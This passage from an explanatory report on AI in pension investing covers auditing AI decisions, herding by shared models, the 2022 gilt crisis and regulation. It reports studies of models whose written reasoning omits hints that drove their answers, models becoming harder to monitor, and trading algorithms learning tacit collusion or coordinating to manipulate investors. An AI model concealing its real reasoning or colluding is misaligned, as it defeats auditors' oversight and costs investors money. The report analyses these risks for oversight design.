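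Once that happens, an auditor can read the archive but can no longer query the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a partial solution. The fund records every answer the model gives, and the auditor reruns the surrounding code using those answers. This can confirm, without the model, that the portfolio followed from the 6.2% forecast, but it can't show whether the model would have forecast something else if shares had been cheaper. A fund should therefore run the repeated and altered versions when it makes the decision, and archive those results too, because the model will probably be unavailable to an auditor in 2030.

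### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Every agent in the 44-agent system explains its choices in plain English, and Ang and colleagues present these explanations as an audit trail. But a model's written explanation is imperfect evidence of what determined its answer.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They slipped hints about the correct answer into test questions and looked for cases in which a model had evidently used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In the rest, a reader of the reasoning would have thought the model had worked out the answer itself. Both models are several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

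Newer evidence from investing concerns the quality of the reasons more than their honesty. Zhao and colleagues used another AI model to score how well models' written reasoning identified the rules that applied and dealt with conflicts between them.

| Model | Decisions that met the hard limits | Score for reasoning about the rules (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 0.62 |
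| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Max | 61% | 0.51 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 obeyed the limits about as often as Gemini. But many of its acceptable decisions showed little sign that it had checked the rules, and some relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio. An auditor who looked only at the trades would have rated the two models equally. DeepSeek's reasoning suggests that it might obey the limits less often if the market changed.

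Auditors may also become less able to use a model's reasoning as evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Human managers' explanations have the same weakness. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. A fund manager who explains in December why they bought a share in March may also sincerely give the wrong reason.

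An auditor can test an AI system's reasons for a decision by having the model make the decision again with a different share price and no memory of the first attempt. The auditor can repeat this thirty times in an afternoon, but can't do it with a human manager, who would remember the original decision. An AI system's written reasons are more useful than a person's if the auditor runs these tests. Otherwise they are probably less useful than a person's, because a model can write a convincing explanation for almost any decision.

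Even an invented explanation can be useful if it commits the system to something. The final agent's memo lists the conditions that would invalidate the portfolio, so an auditor can later check whether any of them occurred and how the system responded.

### The people who review

People tend to defer to automated advice, which could weaken the safeguard of having an investment committee approve an AI system's portfolio. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, measured this tendency among 27 radiologists, who read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only about 20% correctly, and the most experienced about 45%.

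Trustees have weeks to consider a portfolio, which should help. But many trustees aren't investment professionals, whereas the radiologists had trained for the judgments they were making. American pension plans named a lack of expertise as their main barrier to using more AI.

Ang and colleagues recognise that a committee may "rubber-stamp" the memo, and compare this to pilots losing track of what the autopilot is doing. They suggest requiring the committee to record its response whenever the system flags a departure from the investment policy. In March 2026 the committee would have recorded two responses, one for each soft limit the portfolio missed. The rule is sensible and would take little effort to follow, but it covers only what the system flags. The committee wouldn't have had to respond to the 6.2% forecast, because the forecast didn't depart from any target.

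Such records can also become a formality. A committee that has approved all 40 departures in five years may have been right every time, or it may have stopped reading. One way to find out is for somebody outside the committee to plant errors in a few draft memos, such as a misquoted limit or weights that add up to 104%, and correct them before any trade takes place. Airports test their security staff similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. A test with ten errors is imprecise, since a committee that finds six could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. But finding only one would be alarming enough to act on.

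The order in which committee members see information probably matters too. They could write down how much they would hold in shares before opening the memo, then discuss any large gap between their figures and the system's. The CFA Institute post also suggests regular "agent challenge" sessions, in which the committee considers how the system might fail instead of approving its latest proposal.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

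Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company they audit can replace them. The CFA Institute's *Guidance Statement on Verifier Independence When Verifying Fiduciary Managers* (2025) covers firms that manage investments for British pension schemes. It bars verifiers from testing their own work or making management decisions, and disclosing a conflict of interest isn't enough to resolve it. A verifier that turns out not to have been independent must withdraw its earlier reports, but the manager still appoints the verifier.

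These rules concern performance figures, but they would apply fairly well to an audit of AI. For example, a consultant who had written the agents' instructions or chosen their benchmark could not then audit the results. The rules also treat companies under common ownership as connected. They don't mention an auditor and a manager linked only by their use of the same AI model, though such an auditor might well miss the same errors as the manager.

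Good evidence from pollution auditing indicates that the way auditors are appointed and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't separate the effect of the payment source from the effects of the other changes.

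It would be better for the trustees to appoint the auditor than for the manager to do it, but trustees who chose an AI system also have some interest in hearing that it works. The Gujarat arrangement is stronger, because a regulator assigns the auditors and pays them from a levy on all schemes. Members would bear the cost under either arrangement.

### Using one AI to audit another

An AI auditor could examine every decision a system makes, whereas people can examine only a sample. Its ability to find errors seems to depend heavily on what it reads. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) built a simulated supply chain in which six AI agents each completed a step and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps and asked a different model to identify that step. The table gives the share of cases this auditor got right.

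| Agents in the chain | Had any agent named the true source? | Auditor read the agents' reports | Auditor read the raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 60.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 69.4% |

When the agents had missed the true source of a fault, an auditor that read their reports found it far less often than the 20% expected from guessing. In 95% of cases it chose one of the steps the agents had suggested. It also repeated false accusations. When there was no fault but an agent had raised an alarm, the auditor still blamed a step 34% of the time in one chain and 63% in the other.

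Most of the problem came from a single line in each report, where the agent named the step it suspected. Arslan deleted that line and left everything else unchanged. In the GPT-4.1 mini chain, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4% to 45% when the agents had missed the source, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% when they had found it. At these rates, deleting the line helps on average if the agents are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. It also helped two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, recover from wrong suggestions. In a second simulation, about software delivery, the deletion brought larger gains and had no clear drawback.

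Nobody has repeated this experiment with investment decisions, and the main auditor was a fairly small model. But the final memo in the 44-agent system presents the evidence together with the conclusion, like the reports that misled Arslan's auditor, so an AI auditor that read only the memo would probably agree with it.

AI reviewers can do well when they examine the work itself. In Vaid's experiments, one that did so rejected nearly every cheat. A fund could give its AI auditor the custodian's records, the archived data and the code, have it record its findings, and only then show it the agents' own conclusions. The auditor should run on a different company's model from the agents, to reduce the chance of shared mistakes. Human auditors would still need to recheck some of its work, and they could borrow a rule from GIPS, under which a verifier who finds errors has to take a larger sample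 or do further checks.

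## What happens if many funds rely on the same models

Auditors examine one fund at a time, so a decision can pass all their checks and still be dangerous if many funds make it in the same week. Suppose a fund with £1 billion decides to sell £50 million of government bonds. Its risk model assumes that it can sell at about today's price, which is true while few others are selling. If a thousand similar funds react to the same news in the same way, they will try to sell £50 billion at once, and the price will fall far below what each fund's model assumed.

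### Ten funds with the same error

Every forecast is partly wrong. If funds make their errors independently, some buy too much of an asset and others too little, so their mistakes largely cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the error that remains. If N forecasters each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two forecasters' errors is ρ, then:

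variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Only the first term shrinks as more forecasters join. The table applies this to funds that forecast the return on shares with a typical error of 2 percentage points.

| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average error, ten funds | 0.10σ² | 0.82σ² |
| Typical average error, ten funds | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |
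| Typical average error, 1,000 funds | 0.06 points | 1.8 points |

The ten correlated funds provide about as much diversity as 1.2 independent ones, and adding another 990 hardly helps.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much capital AI agents need to cover large losses. A single agent needs $2,245. In a group of 256, each agent needs $153 if they are independent and $782 if they share a base model. These amounts depend on the paper's assumptions, but they show that a shared model can reduce the benefit of diversification.

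### The British pension crisis of 2022

In September 2022, British pension funds nearly broke the market for British government bonds, known as gilts. Each fund had done something that seemed prudent, which makes the crisis the best example of what can go wrong, even though AI did not cause it.

Many defined-benefit schemes wanted to hedge against falling interest rates without putting all their money into gilts. They used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than their clients' money would cover and pledge assets to the lenders as collateral. These strategies hedged well over £1 trillion of pension liabilities. The danger came from rising rates:

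1. A scheme puts £100 million into an LDI fund, which borrows £200 million and holds £300 million of twenty-year gilts.
2. Yields rise by one percentage point, and the gilts lose about 18%. They are now worth £246 million, which leaves £46 million after the debt.
3. The fund now holds more than five times its own money in gilts, and its lenders call for more collateral. To get back to three times, the scheme must add £36 million or the fund must sell £108 million of gilts.
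4. If the scheme can't find the cash in time, the fund sells. Other funds are selling too, so gilt prices fall and yields rise further.
5. The higher yields cause new losses and new collateral calls.

On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Within four trading days, the yield on thirty-year gilts rose from under 4% to above 5%. The Bank of England later told parliament that LDI managers had warned of having to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts, in a market that normally traded about £12 billion a day.

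On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day, and the thirty-year yield fell by about a percentage point the same day. The Bank later doubled the daily limit but bought only £19.3 billion in total before it stopped on 14 October. It sold the gilts at a profit over the following months. Bank staff estimated that forced selling by LDI funds accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

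Most of these schemes had enough assets but were short of cash they could hand over within days. Higher yields had reduced the value of the pensions they owed, so many were better funded than before.

### Whether language models choose alike

An AI version of this crisis would require many models to make similar decisions at the same time. Ross and colleagues tested this by giving seven models 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and fair value, and compared the rest. The remaining trades were correlated, more strongly among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs they compared all came from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

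Even when a model is given different instructions, its choices may look varied but still add up to much the same portfolio. Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* describes a test by Steven Edwards, who had GPT-4o, now an old model, play 100 investors with different philosophies and pick fifty American shares as each one. The individual lists varied a good deal and named 1,059 companies in all. But the fifty most popular shares overlapped by 92% with the list GPT-4o gave without a persona, and just 25 of the investors produced about 88% of the full group's list. Edwards thinks the model's picks mostly reflected how prominent companies are in the media.

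Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor who has studied language models trading in simulated markets, has raised the same concern with European regulators. Sury writes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that Lopez-Lira found that agents built on similar models respond to similar market signals in correlated ways. If dozens of funds use the same two or three models and the same news feeds, Sury expects them to end up with the same positions.

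Funds can sell together without copying each other. If they all use the same model to analyze the same news, they may reach the same conclusion separately. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) is therefore only partly reassuring. In it, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee put language models through a classic laboratory test of herding. Each trader in the test has a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own hints than people do and copied others less.

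Such agreement can help or harm a market. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single asset and gradually replaced random traders with AI agents. With accurate information, the agents kept the price closer to fair value. The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, down from 100% with neutral comments. The test was harsh, because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, and real news is seldom unanimous.

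Central banks are now running tests closer to what a pension fund does. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan to compare how AI agents and rule-based managers allocate a simulated portfolio, and to look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. The project was still under way in late November.

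### Why trading contests seem to show the opposite

In the Alpha Arena contest, six models with identical instructions got very different results. This doesn't suggest that models act alike, but it can be consistent with the finding that they do.

Models can agree on the direction of a trade but not on its size. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite traded about 30% more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to the same mispricing. When a fund trades with borrowed money, a difference of that size can determine whether it has a good fortnight or a ruinous one. Similarly, the six models in Wang's replay of 2020 earned very different returns, yet as a group they sold most of their shares as the market fell. Their selling could not affect prices in a replay, but it would have deepened the crash in a real market where such agents held much of the money.

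A correlation between funds' errors can be hard to see in any two funds and still dominate the average error of a large group. If two funds' errors have a correlation of 0.3, one fund's error explains only 9% of the variation in the other's, and anyone comparing them would call them different. But the average error of a thousand such funds is still 55% as large as a single fund's, compared with 3% if the errors were independent. Market prices depend on what the accounts have in common, which is hard to see in a contest between six accounts because it mostly shows their differences.

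### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading algorithms can also learn to act together and profit at other investors' expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied speculators who know more than the market about an asset's value. When they compete, they trade heavily, the price soon reflects what they know, and their profits shrink. If they all held back, each would earn more, but any one of them could gain by trading heavily while the others held back.

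Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with algorithms that learn by trial and error. The algorithms learned to hold back from heavy trading in two ways, without any agreement or communication. In one, they respond to an unusual price move, which suggests that somebody has traded too heavily, by trading heavily themselves for a while. This makes it unprofitable for any one algorithm to stop holding back. In the other, an algorithm tries a large trade, loses money through bad luck and stops making large trades. If all the algorithms wrongly learn to avoid large trades, they all earn more than they would by competing.

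Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can't be collusion without an agreement. This is a fair point about the word, and it matters legally because competition law generally looks for an agreement, but a pension fund that gets a worse price loses the same money either way.

These algorithms are much simpler than language models and need a great many rounds of practice, so an AI system that sets a fund's allocation twice a year could hardly learn this behaviour. It is more plausible among the traders a fund buys from and sells to. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer work by Dou and Goldstein in which AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise. A fund whose agent followed trends would be an easy target. *Bank of England warns AI trading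 agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that AI trading agents could collude and threaten liquidity.

### What the authorities say

The Bank of England's warnings about AI have grown stronger during 2026. In April its deputy governor, Breeden, told parliament that financial firms weren't yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Breeden later said it was "unlikely to be realistic" for a human to approve every action by an AI agent (quoted in FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents,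 both individually and in groups.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England thinks AI agents could cause harm even if each one works as intended. It cites an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

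In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of the G20 countries, listed correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI. It has since drawn up 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, on matters such as management oversight, testing and incidents. These mostly concern how a firm runs its own systems, so many firms could follow all of them and still sell on the same day.

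The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published guidance in 2021 saying that fund managers should make senior staff responsible for AI, test it and supervise outside suppliers. A 2025 IOSCO report also covers the risk of relying on a few providers. IOSCO cannot impose rules on a pension fund directly, and it does not oppose the use of AI in investment decisions.

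### Human herds and patient buyers

Investors also herd without AI. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) recounts that in October 1987, between $60 billion and $90 billion of American shares were managed using formulas known as portfolio insurance, which triggered sales as prices fell. In 2026, hedge funds that had used borrowed money to make similar bets on government bonds cut their positions, which the Bank of England believes helped push up French yields. American pension plans already copy their neighbours' investments and share consultants. Nobody has measured whether funds using the same AI model would invest more alike than funds using the same consultant.

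AI would probably make funds react faster. A committee that meets every quarter is too slow to join a four-day panic, but slowness also did damage in 2022, when some LDI funds had to sell assets because their clients' trustees couldn't move money quickly enough. An AI agent with authority to transfer collateral within the hour could have prevented some of those sales.

Long-term investors can also steady a market by buying when others sell. Suppose a fund has £60 in shares and £40 in bonds, and shares fall by 30%. Its shares are now worth £42 out of £82, so it has to buy £7.20 more to bring shares back to 60% of the fund. If many funds do this together, their buying supports the price.

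But a long horizon doesn't guarantee that a fund can buy in a crash. The British schemes in 2022 owed pensions for decades to come, yet borrowing forced their LDI funds to sell. A fund also has to be willing to buy, and Wang's agents mostly weren't in the 2020 replay. Trustees who want an AI system to buy in a crash should limit borrowing and make rebalancing a hard rule instead of leaving it to the system's judgement.

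### Which remedies would help

The obvious remedy is to use models from several companies, which limits the damage from one faulty model. Kohli tested this in a simulated market where AI agents advise many small investors. When one provider's model misread the news for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if 80% of the agents used that model, and by 0.19% if 10% did.

It did almost nothing to reduce the worst market-wide sell-offs, because these came mainly from shared rules for cutting risk, such as selling when volatility rises. Combining more varied rules, trades spread over several days and a limit on the agents' share of trading made the sell-offs 63% smaller. Kohli's agents follow formulas and aren't real language models, so the figures depend heavily on the assumptions. But the result fits what happened in 2022, when the LDI funds had similar collateral rules and didn't need a shared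 forecast to sell at the same time.

Using several model families would also do little to reduce errors that all the models share. Ross and colleagues estimate that the average error of ten different models would have about 53% of the variance of a single model's error, and that adding more models could reduce this only to about 48%.

A fund could instead build disagreement into its own system. Ang and colleagues designed a system that includes an agent for this purpose, the "adversarial diversifier". In the March 2026 run, 18 of the other 20 portfolio agents voted its proposal the worst, and it received 2.7% of the final weight. Such an agent may help one fund notice what it has missed, but two funds that rent the same system would get the same dissenting agent.

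More personalised strategies could also reduce herding, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. Pension funds have good reason to personalise, because a scheme with mostly retired members needs different investments from one with mostly young workers. Edwards's test suggests that describing the fund differently in the instructions may not be enough. Giving each agent its fund's actual liabilities and its own hard limits would probably reduce herding more.

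The Bank of England has also explored "kill switches" that would stop AI trading in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Stopping every AI agent would include those that were buying, and a switch would help only if people were ready to take over. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, therefore proposes dividing markets into segments to preserve a human fallback.

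No single fund can solve the problem of many funds relying on the same model, because its trustees can't see how many others use it. Each fund also has a reason to choose the most capable model, even if all of them would be safer if they used different ones. A supervisor could ask funds which models they use and check how closely their trades move together.

Larger reserves protect a fund whether people or AI agents start the selling. In 2023 the Bank of England recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. The fund in the earlier example, with £300 million of gilts and £100 million of its own money, would lose about £114 million in such a rise, so it would have to borrow much less to meet the standard.
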